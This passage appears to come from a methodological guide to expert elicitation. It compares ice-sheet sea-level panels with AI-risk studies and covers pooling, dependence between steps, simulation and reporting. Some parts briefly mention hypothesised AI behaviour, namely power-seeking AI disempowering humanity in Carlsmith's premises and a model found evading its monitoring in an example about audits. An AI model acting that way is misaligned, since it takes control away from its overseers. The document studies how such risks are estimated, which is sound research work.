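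| Experts and weights | Mean rise by 2100 at 2 °C | Mean rise by 2100 at 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, equal weights | 34 cm | 86 cm |
| The best eight, equal weights | 25 cm | 63 cm |
| The best eight, performance weights | 24 cm | 59 cm |
| Experts 3 and 14, performance weights | 27 cm | 56 cm |

At 5 °C, leaving out 12 experts lowers the mean by 23 cm, and weighting the remaining eight by performance lowers it by another 4 cm. From these figures, the excluded experts' estimates of the rise work out to an average of about 100 cm. As with Petra in the AI example, the cutoff had more effect than the exact weights.

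The seed scores are not a strong reason to think that 100 cm is too high. The excluded experts gave narrower ranges on the seeds, with an average informativeness of about 1.95 against 1.47 for the eight who passed, and narrow ranges make it easy to fail a calibration test. If experts consistently guess too high, the true values should fall low in their distributions. In Nane and Cooke's data, the average position of the true values was between the 40th and the 57th percentile for each of the 20 experts, so none of them was an obvious optimist or pessimist, at least on these questions.

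Experts with good scores can still disagree about the target. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalyze the 5 °C case and find that expert 3 expected an average rise of 79 cm and expert 14 expected 43 cm. These two experts had the best calibration scores and together hold 58% of the weight. The seed questions provide almost no basis for choosing between their projections.

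### Conditional answers in the tail

The 2018 panel also answered conditional questions about pairs of quantities, such as runoff and discharge in Greenland. The analysts asked how likely one quantity was to exceed its median if the other exceeded its own, then asked the same about the 95th percentiles. Experts could answer in numbers or in words. "Strong positive" dependence meant a probability of 0.8 for both questions, and independence meant 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

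Nine quantities form 36 pairs, too many to ask about, so the analysts kept ten pairs and added three links between ice sheets. They asked only about 2100 with 5 °C of warming and applied the answers to every other case.

Kurowicka and colleagues compared the projections with and without these answers. The mean rise was 59 cm either way, but including the answers raised the probability that the ice sheets add more than 2 meters by 2100 from 1% to 4.8%. An analyst who assumed independence would have underestimated the probability of this extreme outcome by a factor of almost five, and checking the average would not have revealed the mistake.

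The conditional answers weren't always easy to reconcile. Expert 27 saw no overall connection between Greenland's runoff and its snow accumulation, but strong dependence between their extremes. The expert also saw strong dependence between discharge and each of the other two. The analysts could not find a model that matched all these answers. The expert put the probability of extreme runoff given extreme discharge at 0.7, but the closest model gave 0.47.

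For all 16 seed questions, the experts gave ranges for single quantities, so their scores are no evidence that their conditional probabilities are accurate. These unscored conditional probabilities account for most of the 4.8%.

### Later models and observations

Models of Antarctica don't yet provide a clear standard for judging the panels. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* (2017) fits a simple ice-sheet model to observations and gets a 90% range of about 0 to 30 cm for Antarctica's contribution by 2100. It finds this comparable to earlier "expert assessments", but most of the studies it lists as such are model projections. One of those studies allows tall ice cliffs to collapse under their own weight, and gives averages of 64 and 105 cm under different assumptions. Bamber and colleagues' Antarctic projections lie between those of models with and without collapsing cliffs, but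 these models differ so much that this is only weak evidence of accuracy.

*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* (2017) fits a model to expert judgments about Antarctica, then adds modern measurements and evidence from the distant past. The 90% range for 2100 barely changes, from 14–55 cm to 15–55 cm, which suggests that the experts' views are consistent with the data, but also that the data do little to constrain estimates for 2100. The upper tail depends considerably on how the modelers interpret the experts' answers.

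Observations will take longer to test the projections. The earliest date in the 2018 study is 2050, for which the 2 °C projection has a median of 10 cm since 2000 and a 90% range of 1 to 27 cm. If the ice sheets added an average of 1 mm a year through 2025, the total so far would be 2.5 cm, and reaching the median would require an average of 3 mm a year until 2050. If the rate instead stayed at 1 mm a year, the total in 2050 would be 5 cm, still well within the range.

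Expert opinion may change again before then. Averaging the 2018 panel's projections for 2 °C and 5 °C gives a median of about 30 cm and a 95th percentile of about 120 cm, without the added ice loss. The 2013 study's figures for about 3.5 °C were 29 and 84 cm. This rough comparison suggests that the upper tail grew most. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning", in which researchers discover new ways for the ice to behave and experts become less certain. A repeated AI panel could also give wider ranges than the first, even if neither panel made a mistake.

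### How the IPCC used the ice-sheet panel

The 2018 panel was much more worried than the IPCC had been in 2013. The IPCC's likely range for sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 under high emissions was 6 to 35 cm. Bamber and colleagues adjusted the panel's results to a similar level of warming and got a likely range with an upper limit of 94 cm.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC left the panel's answers out of its main sea-level projections, which gave a likely total rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under very high emissions. It used the answers, together with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, in a separate "low confidence" projection that raised the upper limit to 1.6 meters. The IPCC also warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters.

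The IPCC therefore treated the elicited tail as a warning for planners and did not average it with better-supported estimates. A low-confidence projection is useful to someone designing a flood barrier to last a century, even if nobody can say whether the probability of a 2-meter rise is 1% or 5%. The same treatment would suit a panel's answers about H, which have even less evidence behind them.

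## How AI risk studies have elicited their probabilities

Published studies of AI risk have used chains of premises, structured panels and large surveys. Nobody can yet check their main answers, but we can compare the researchers' methods: what conditions they stated, who answered and by what procedure, whether they tested the experts with seed questions, how they combined the answers, and what they assumed about dependence between steps.

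### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy made an early attempt to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021). He used a chain of premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking.

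Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, which *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the premises. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers who answered all six | Superforecasters' median |
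|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 25–90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
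| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

Carlsmith got 5% by multiplying the probabilities he gave his six premises. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 his overall estimate was above 10%.

The overall estimates, including those from three reviewers who did not answer every premise, ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median was about 3% and the average about 17%, so pooling by the average instead of the median makes the result about six times as high.

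The chain shows where people disagree. Multiplying the premise probabilities gives 0.5% for the reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner and 44% for Daniel Kokotajlo, a factor of 84, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise. Kokotajlo's stated overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his premise probabilities. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

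The superforecasters thought the first three premises together were about twice as likely as Carlsmith did, and the last three about 50 times less likely. Evidence about AI progress would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their median overall estimate, so their result also depends on whether the analyst multiplies each forecaster's probabilities before taking the median or takes the median for each premise first.

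Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for proper forecasting. An outsider could not look up whether incentives were "strong", for example. The last premise is largely a moral judgment, which no seed question could test. Carlsmith also reworded the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

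### SaferAI's question about the hardest task

In SaferAI's pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked about a single step in one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a large company. They asked for the probability that the group succeeds in creating and deploying malware, given that it has completed the earlier steps and has full access to an AI model. The baseline probability, without a model, was 25% and came from professional forecasters in another study.

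The researchers described the model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. For each exercise, Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed if each were the hardest exercise the model could solve.

The answers form a curve that maps benchmark performance to probability. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest exercise it solves and read off the estimate without reconvening the panel. But experts have to infer the model's general ability from one exercise, and then infer what criminals could do with that ability.

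Eleven of 20 invited experts accepted, and seven contributed to at least some of the estimates the paper lists. Only five of them gave answers for the harder exercises. The workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

The experts thought the models of the time would raise the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%. Their estimates for a model that could solve the hardest exercises ranged from 40% to 65%.

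Much of that spread came from a split between the two discussion groups. Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model able to solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought real operations are messier than self-contained exercises and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the fourth exercise, the three group A members who answered averaged 52% before discussion and 58% after. The two group B members who answered averaged 34% before and 33% after.

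The gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 points. Even the first estimates were not fully independent, because each group had already discussed three exercises. The groups may have started with different views or formed them during discussion. A final joint discussion would have exposed each group to the other's argument.

A short condition also leaves many details unspecified. Experts on the panel asked how strong the company's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or had done so once. Some said seeing the exercises in order of difficulty made them feel they should give a higher answer each time. Giving half the panel a different order would show how large that effect is.

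### SaferAI's full risk model

SaferAI later built nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. It used simulated experts for the other eight models.

The methodology by Murray and colleagues fixes some of the pilot's problems. It now defines the "hardest task" as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, while usually failing at anything harder. Experts received background data on each step, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. However, the questionnaire was much longer, because ten factors at five levels of AI ability require 50 sets of estimates per round. The researchers skipped any probability whose baseline was already 85% or more.

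The model calculates expected annual damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

and breaks P(success) into steps that must all succeed. By the chain rule, each step's probability should be conditional on every earlier step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes asking only for the probability given the previous step, on the grounds that one failure ends the attack.

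That shortcut works if experts take success at one step to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. Otherwise it can lose information. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.3. The true chance of completing seven steps is about 24%. If experts account for only one earlier success in each estimate, the product of their estimates is 11%, because a run of successes is much stronger evidence of skill than a single success. Writing "given that all earlier steps have succeeded" in every question would avoid the problem.

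Stating the AI model's ability in every question removes one shared cause of the steps' outcomes, since all the steps then assume the same model, but the attackers' skill and the victims' defenses can still differ.

Each run of the simulation uses the answers of one randomly chosen expert, which preserves differences in general outlook between experts. But it then draws each factor separately from that expert's ranges. If an expert is unsure how useful AI is to criminals in general, several factors should be high or low together. Separate draws let the errors cancel, so each expert's range for the total will probably be too narrow, for the same reason that the error bands in the Reactor Safety Study were too narrow.

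Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models omit another link, between how many people attempt attacks and how often attacks succeed. Suppose two cases are equally likely, one with 10 attackers and a 10% success rate, and the other with 30 attackers and a 30% success rate. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 4. The models also assign no probability to routes outside the diagram, and they cover roughly the next 12 months. Using the same curve years later would assume that defenders had not adapted.

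### How much SaferAI's experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the assumed ability of the AI model, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed one.

A few high estimates had a large effect on the total. The mean simulated annual damage was above the middle half of the results, so at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean. A single "expected damage" figure would not show that most outcomes were lower. In the C-M-F-H example, Petra's high answers dominate the average in the same way.

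The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's mean gave wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the mean and the width of their range averaged 0.38, and ran from 0.08 to 0.80. The researchers treat a high correlation as a sign that an expert has taken the disagreement into account. It doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert who was right and justifiably confident when everyone else was wrong would score badly.

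Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. An automatic check would catch both while the experts were still filling in the form.

Two of the other eight models gave a lower expected risk with current AI than without it. One reason was that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. SaferAI's formula for the mean of a quantity is

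(lowest possible value + 4 × best guess + highest possible value) / 6

A baseline with a best guess of 30 and limits of 10 and 170 has a mean of 50. If the estimate with AI has the same best guess but limits of 20 and 40, its mean is 30. The model then shows a 40% fall in risk even though the best guess hasn't changed. To measure the difference AI makes, an analyst should elicit both figures from the same people in the same way.

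SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for finding the assumptions that matter most, such as whether success on a benchmark carries over to real attacks.

### Choosing indicators with conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute builds conditional trees by starting from a distant outcome and looking for earlier events that would change people's estimates of its probability. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting platform, the original study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

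Interviewers helped each expert build a small network of events leading to that outcome. Forecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of the outcome if the event happened and if it did not. These answers show how informative each event would be. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 4% probability, and consider three possible indicators.

| Indicator | Its probability | Outcome if it happens | Outcome if it doesn't | Average change in the forecast |
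|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 2% | 3.2 points |
| B | 50% | 5% | 3% | 1.0 points |
| C | 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.9 points |

Indicator C would be alarming, but it is so unlikely that, on average, we learn little from asking about it. Indicator A is the best question to follow. The Institute's measure of information differs from this simple average, but the principle is the same. In the Institute's test with eight superforecasters, questions that came from the trees and would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

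That test measures how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, so it shows that the questions seemed relevant to them, but it cannot show that the indicators predict catastrophe. The ninefold figure is also uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. For a pathway study, the method is better for choosing steps and warning signs than for estimating the final probability.

### The biological-risk study

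The Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters thought a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was. The median expert put the baseline annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Participants also estimated how safeguards would change the risk.

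These conditions are better than most because an outsider could check whether a model had reached a particular test score. The meaning of the fivefold rise is less clear. If 0.3% is an overall forecast that already allows for such models, a forecaster who gives 1.5% with them could give them a probability of at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%, even if the risk without them were zero. If 0.3% is the risk without such models, there is no such limit. An analyst should ask each expert for the probability of the condition and for the risk with and without it, and check each expert's answers separately, because medians need not be consistent in this way.

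By comparison, forecasters only about doubled their estimates of the risk of an outbreak when they supposed that a repeat of the laboratory trial with novices would find a fivefold benefit. The earlier condition combined several abilities and the panels were different, so we can't tell from the two ratios whether the experts found test scores or direct evidence about laboratory work more persuasive, though one might expect the direct evidence to matter more.

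Parry and colleagues report that forecasters' predictions of an outbreak moved much closer together after they learned the trial's actual results and saw each other's answers. Most forecasters also lowered their predictions slightly. They received both kinds of information at once, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from each.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population.

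The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

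The 10% and 2% figures for risk by 2100 are ordinary conditional probabilities. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because the world that produces rapid progress may also be dangerous for other reasons.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies and governments are in a reckless race. Rapid progress has probability 0.9 if they are and 0.1 if they aren't. The race itself creates the danger, so catastrophe has probability 0.11 with a race and 0.01 without one, whatever the speed of progress. Then

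P(catastrophe | rapid) = (0.9 × 0.11) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.10

P(catastrophe | slow) = (0.1 × 0.11) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.02

These figures match the panel's medians, but in this example speed has no effect. A government that slowed progress without ending the race would leave the risk at 6%, its average over the two cases. To reduce the risk, it would have to deal with the race.

The panel probably thought that speed causes some of the danger. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this. The bias could go the other way if panelists took news of slow progress as a sign that a war had damaged chip factories and made the world more dangerous.

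The scenarios also describe what AI can do by 2030, not how fast it gets there. In some worlds that fit the slow scenario, AI may never become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe this century. A policy that delays AI by ten years would not produce such a world, because the same systems would still be built. A question about the policy should therefore specify that each level of AI ability arrives later, for an unrelated reason such as an earthquake that halts production of advanced chips.

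Experts also differed over what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of catastrophe from any cause at 15% and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Some argued that AI would be involved in nearly every route to disaster, while others saw large risks from routes without AI. Two people who expect the same wars and epidemics could therefore give different answers because they disagree about how much to attribute to AI.

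### Why the 272-expert study gives much higher figures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe over the next five years from each of 24 kinds of AI risk. They put it at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 if organizations and governments carried on as usual, and highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safeguards, they put it above 5% for every risk.

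The Institute's panel gave catastrophe by 2030 a probability between 0.08% and 1%, depending on the scenario. Different time spans can't explain the gap between these figures and the Delphi figures, because both cover the period to 2030. The contrast is more striking if the Delphi figures are compared with the Institute's figures for 2100, since a longer period should give a higher probability.

The definitions explain a lot of the difference. The Delphi study counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, which is less than a hundredth of the Institute's threshold. It also counted losses of more than $100 billion and harm to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues concede that these thresholds may not be equally severe.

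The financial threshold could be fairly easy to reach if experts added up losses over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, which would total about $105 billion over five years at the same rate. Only part of that involves AI, but an expert who counted all AI-assisted fraud worldwide could reach the threshold without imagining any single disaster.

Another question in the Institute's survey, with a similar financial threshold, asked how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. This implies a probability of roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, that it happens by then.

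The 16% estimate is much closer to the Delphi figures, so the definition seems to account for most of the gap. It is still below the Delphi study's highest figure, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. The Delphi study's wider range of harms may explain the rest, or the form of its question may have raised the answers.

The Delphi experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Partition dependence may have pulled their answers toward an equal 20% for each level. An expert who believes that catastrophe has a 1% probability but moves a quarter of the way toward 20% will say 5.75%. This could help explain why no risk fell below 5%. Asking half the panel directly about catastrophe alone would test this explanation.

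The summary figures also differ, since Saeri and colleagues report averages and the Institute reports medians. When most people give small probabilities and a few give large ones, the average can be several times the median, as it was for Carlsmith's reviewers. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not errors that the whole panel shares.

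The two panels may hold different views, but nobody has asked both the same question. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from those views and how much from differences in definitions, scales and averages.

The 24 risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, and 18 had a probability of 10% and six a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. If they all came from the same events, it would be no higher than the largest single probability. Saeri and colleagues use the figures, which they describe as summaries of belief and not calibrated frequencies, to rank the risks. The ranking may still be useful if all the figures are too high by a similar factor.

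### Seed questions and weights

None of the main estimates in these studies uses weights based on seed questions.

| Study | Condition | Who answered | Combined result | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | All earlier premises | One author | Product of his own answers | Included through the conditions |
| Superforecasters' reviews | All earlier premises | 21 superforecasters | Median for each question | Included through the conditions |
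| SaferAI's pilot | Hardest task solved, earlier steps complete | Five experts on the harder tasks | Mean | Only one step estimated |
| SaferAI's ransomware model | Hardest task solved, previous step complete | Nine experts | Equal chance of drawing each expert | Kept between experts, ignored within each expert's ranges |
| Biological-risk study | Named AI abilities | 46 experts, 22 forecasters | Median for each group | Only one event estimated |
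| Ninth wave of the Institute's panel | Slow or rapid progress to 2030 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Median for each group | Only one event estimated |
| 272-expert Delphi study | Usual practice or added safeguards | 272 experts | Mean | Overlapping risks kept separate |

In a small test, SaferAI gave an expert reviewer 12 baseline probabilities with reasons, having secretly falsified three of them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer could spot bad estimates in their own field, but it doesn't show whether they could produce good ones. The test also involved only one reviewer and used probabilities for scenarios without advanced AI, where experience is a better guide.

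SaferAI also hopes to register predictions for future trials that compare people working with and without AI. Predicting the results of these trials would be close to answering a seed question, since forecasts of the laboratory trial with novices have already shown that such trials can separate good forecasts from bad ones.

The ninth wave of the Institute's panel asked experts to forecast FBI-recorded cybercrime losses in 2026. The median answer was $25 billion if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The losses will be known long before anyone can say which scenario applies, so these conditional forecasts can't be scored properly until 2030. An unconditional version of the question could be scored much sooner.

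Another question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. An expert who had correctly predicted government action within weeks would still have got the question wrong.

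## Reporting the result and its uncertainty

A single figure such as 1.2% for the C-M-F-H chain doesn't show how unsure the panel is about each step. Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through to the result. For each step, a computer picks a random value from the range for that step. It then multiplies the values together and repeats the process many times. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* describes using 100,000 random values for each quantity an expert estimated.

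### Simulating the chain

A range for the probability of a one-off event can be read as the probabilities an expert might give after learning more. In the shared-cause example, the expert's probability for F is 0.40, but it would become 0.7 or 0.1 if the expert learned whether alignment is hard. The expert's current probability is then the average over the range.

Suppose the earlier illustrative figures are medians, with these 90% ranges:

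| Step | Median | 90% range | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.96 | 1.2 |
| M, given C | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.50 | 2 |
| F, given C and M | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 2 |
| H, given C, M and F | 0.20 | 0.067 to 0.60 | 3 |

Here k is the upper limit divided by the median. For each step, the computer takes a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then calculates

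value = median × k^(z/1.645)

Since z exceeds 1.645 in 5% of draws, the value exceeds the upper limit 5% of the time. Any value above 1 counts as 1. One run might give 0.74, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.31, which multiply to 2.1%.

If the errors are independent, each step gets its own z. To correlate them, the computer uses

z = √ρ × s + √(1 − ρ) × e

where all four steps share the same s in a given run, each step has its own e, and ρ is the correlation between any two steps.

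| Correlation ρ | Median | 90% range | Mean | Share of runs above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.3% to 5% | 1.8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% to 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.08% to 17% | 4.1% | 19% |

Correlation widens the range, as it did for the Reactor Safety Study, and raises the mean, because runs in which every step has a high probability add more to the average than runs in which every step has a low probability subtract. If the ranges cover what the experts might come to believe, the mean is their current probability of the whole pathway. It is therefore the right figure for calculating expected harm, rather than the product of the four medians, which is lower.

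Linking the draws in this way uses a copula, which Murray and colleagues mention but leave out of their models for simplicity. Nobody can measure ρ for an AI panel, so the report should give results for several values. More runs don't help with this problem. With 100,000 runs and independent errors, the mean is accurate to about 0.01 percentage points as a summary of the input ranges, but those ranges are guesses.

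The spread should usually grow as the questions move further from experience. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the distribution of total risk based on human experts' answers had heavier tails when the assumed AI system was more capable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports no such pattern for experts simulated by language models, which is a reason not to rely on these models for the width of a range.

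### Finding what drives the answer

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most to the result. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes having experts sort cards, each naming one factor, first by how strongly it affects the outcome and then by how much it adds to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ. In a four-step chain, the result is proportional to each step's probability, so all four steps affect it equally strongly, but they add very different amounts of uncertainty.

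On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the variances of independent errors add. Each step's share of the total variance is its (ln k)² divided by the sum of (ln k)² across all four steps.

| Step | Result at the ends of this step's range, others at their medians | Share of the variance | 90% range if this step were known to equal its median |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0% to 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% to 5.2% |
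| M | 0.6% to 2.4% | 22% | 0.3% to 4.5% |
| F | 0.6% to 2.4% | 22% | 0.3% to 4.5% |
| H | 0.4% to 3.6% | 55% | 0.4% to 3.3% |

Better evidence about H would narrow the answer most. Better evidence about C, the step that most AI testing concerns, would barely help.

When errors are correlated, the shares need not add up to 100%, because information about one step is also information about the others. Analysts can then use Borgonovo's index, which measures how much the whole distribution of the result changes when one input becomes known. SaferAI calculated it for nine models of cyberattacks and found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so studying only one of them would not have settled the total.

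Disagreement between experts needs a separate analysis. Ines's and Petra's answers differ by a factor of 1.3 on C, 10 on M, 6 on F and 8 on H. A debate between them should start with M, where they disagree most, even though H has the widest range in the simulation.

The analyst should also recalculate the result with each expert removed in turn. The equally weighted whole-chain average of 3.8% rises to 5.6% without Ines and 5.4% without Jonas, but falls to 0.25% without Petra. Changing any single step within the ranges above would lower it less. The analyst should therefore report that the result depends on whether Petra is right, and include her reasons.

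### What the report should contain

Readers need enough detail to repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the study is for, and uses it does not support |
| Questions | Exact wording, definitions, conditions and dates, including any changes made during the study |
| Panel | How the organizers found the experts, who declined, backgrounds and interests |
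| Procedure | Training, background evidence, and how the discussion worked |
| Answers | Every expert's answers before and after discussion, under code names, with reasons |
| Seed questions | The questions, the true answers, and each expert's calibration and informativeness |
| Combined results | Equal weighting and performance weighting, averaged by step and by whole chain |
| Dependence | Shared causes in the model, the values of ρ, and what happens if the steps are independent |
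| Omissions | Pathways left out, and whether each would probably raise or lower the total |
| Revision | The evidence that would lead the analyst to change each estimate |

Each expert should keep the same code name across questions. If "Expert 4" is a different person in each question, readers can't reconstruct one expert's answer for the whole chain or check whether the same person gave high probabilities at every step.

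*Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* uses a similar list to grade reports, marking each item as completely, partly or not reported, but cautions that good reporting does not necessarily mean good methods. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends a review by experts who took no part in the exercise. In an AI elicitation, these reviewers could look for missing pathways, which panelists may overlook after working with the same diagram for several weeks.

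Numbers should accompany any verbal summary. Morgan recounts that when members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency were asked what probabilities they attached to certain words, the lowest probability they counted as "likely" varied among them by four orders of magnitude.

Full publication can be dangerous if a pathway describes how to carry out an attack. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants favored publishing general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. This is reasonable for misuse pathways, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide an embarrassing estimate. An outside reviewer should see everything and confirm publicly that the calculation matches the experts' answers.

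### When one number is misleading

If half of a panel puts the risk near 0.1% and the other half near 20%, the average is about 10%, which no one on the panel believes. Morgan generally prefers to show the range of opinion without combining it, especially when experts use different models of the science, and says analysts should never combine distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. Multiplying uncertain probabilities is non-linear, which is why the order of averaging and multiplying mattered for Ines, Jonas and Petra.

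The average is still the right figure for calculating expected losses if the two camps are equally likely to be right, but it doesn't show how the estimate should change with new evidence. Suppose the worried camp gives a 60% chance that next year's audits will find a model evading its monitoring, and the other camp gives 10%. If the audits find one, the worried camp's weight rises from 50% to 86%, and the average estimate rises from 10% to 17%. If they don't, the worried camp's weight falls to 31% and the average falls to 6%. A reader who knows only the original average can't calculate either new one.

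When experts' estimates cluster around two values, the analyst should report both if the two camps hold different theories and a decision-maker would act differently under each. *This Is What We Don't Know* points out that a Bayesian network can represent only one expert's judgment at a time, so the analyst can run the model once for each camp. If the clusters arose because experts read the question in two ways, the analyst should reword it and ask again.

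Some researchers hold a consensus meeting instead. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the experts' distributions differed too much to pool mathematically, so the experts met online and agreed on one. The single distribution is a usable input but hides the disagreement. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, researchers who study genetically modified crops first reported mostly averages, minimums and maximums, but later published less aggregated results because they considered the disagreement one of their main findings.

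### Is probability the wrong language?

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that expressing ignorance as a probability is often a mistake, though everything so far assumes that experts should do so.

If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because at least one side has a star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because at most four sides could have one. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about the hidden sides. The probability of a star is 1/3 if you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, or 5/12 if you give each hidden side an even chance of having a star. Any single probability depends on such an assumption, but belief and plausibility do not.

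Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is one minus the second. He calculates probability as the first divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might therefore mean (0.25, 0.75, 0) or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). In the first case, the expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly against catastrophe, while in the second, the expert has almost no evidence either way.

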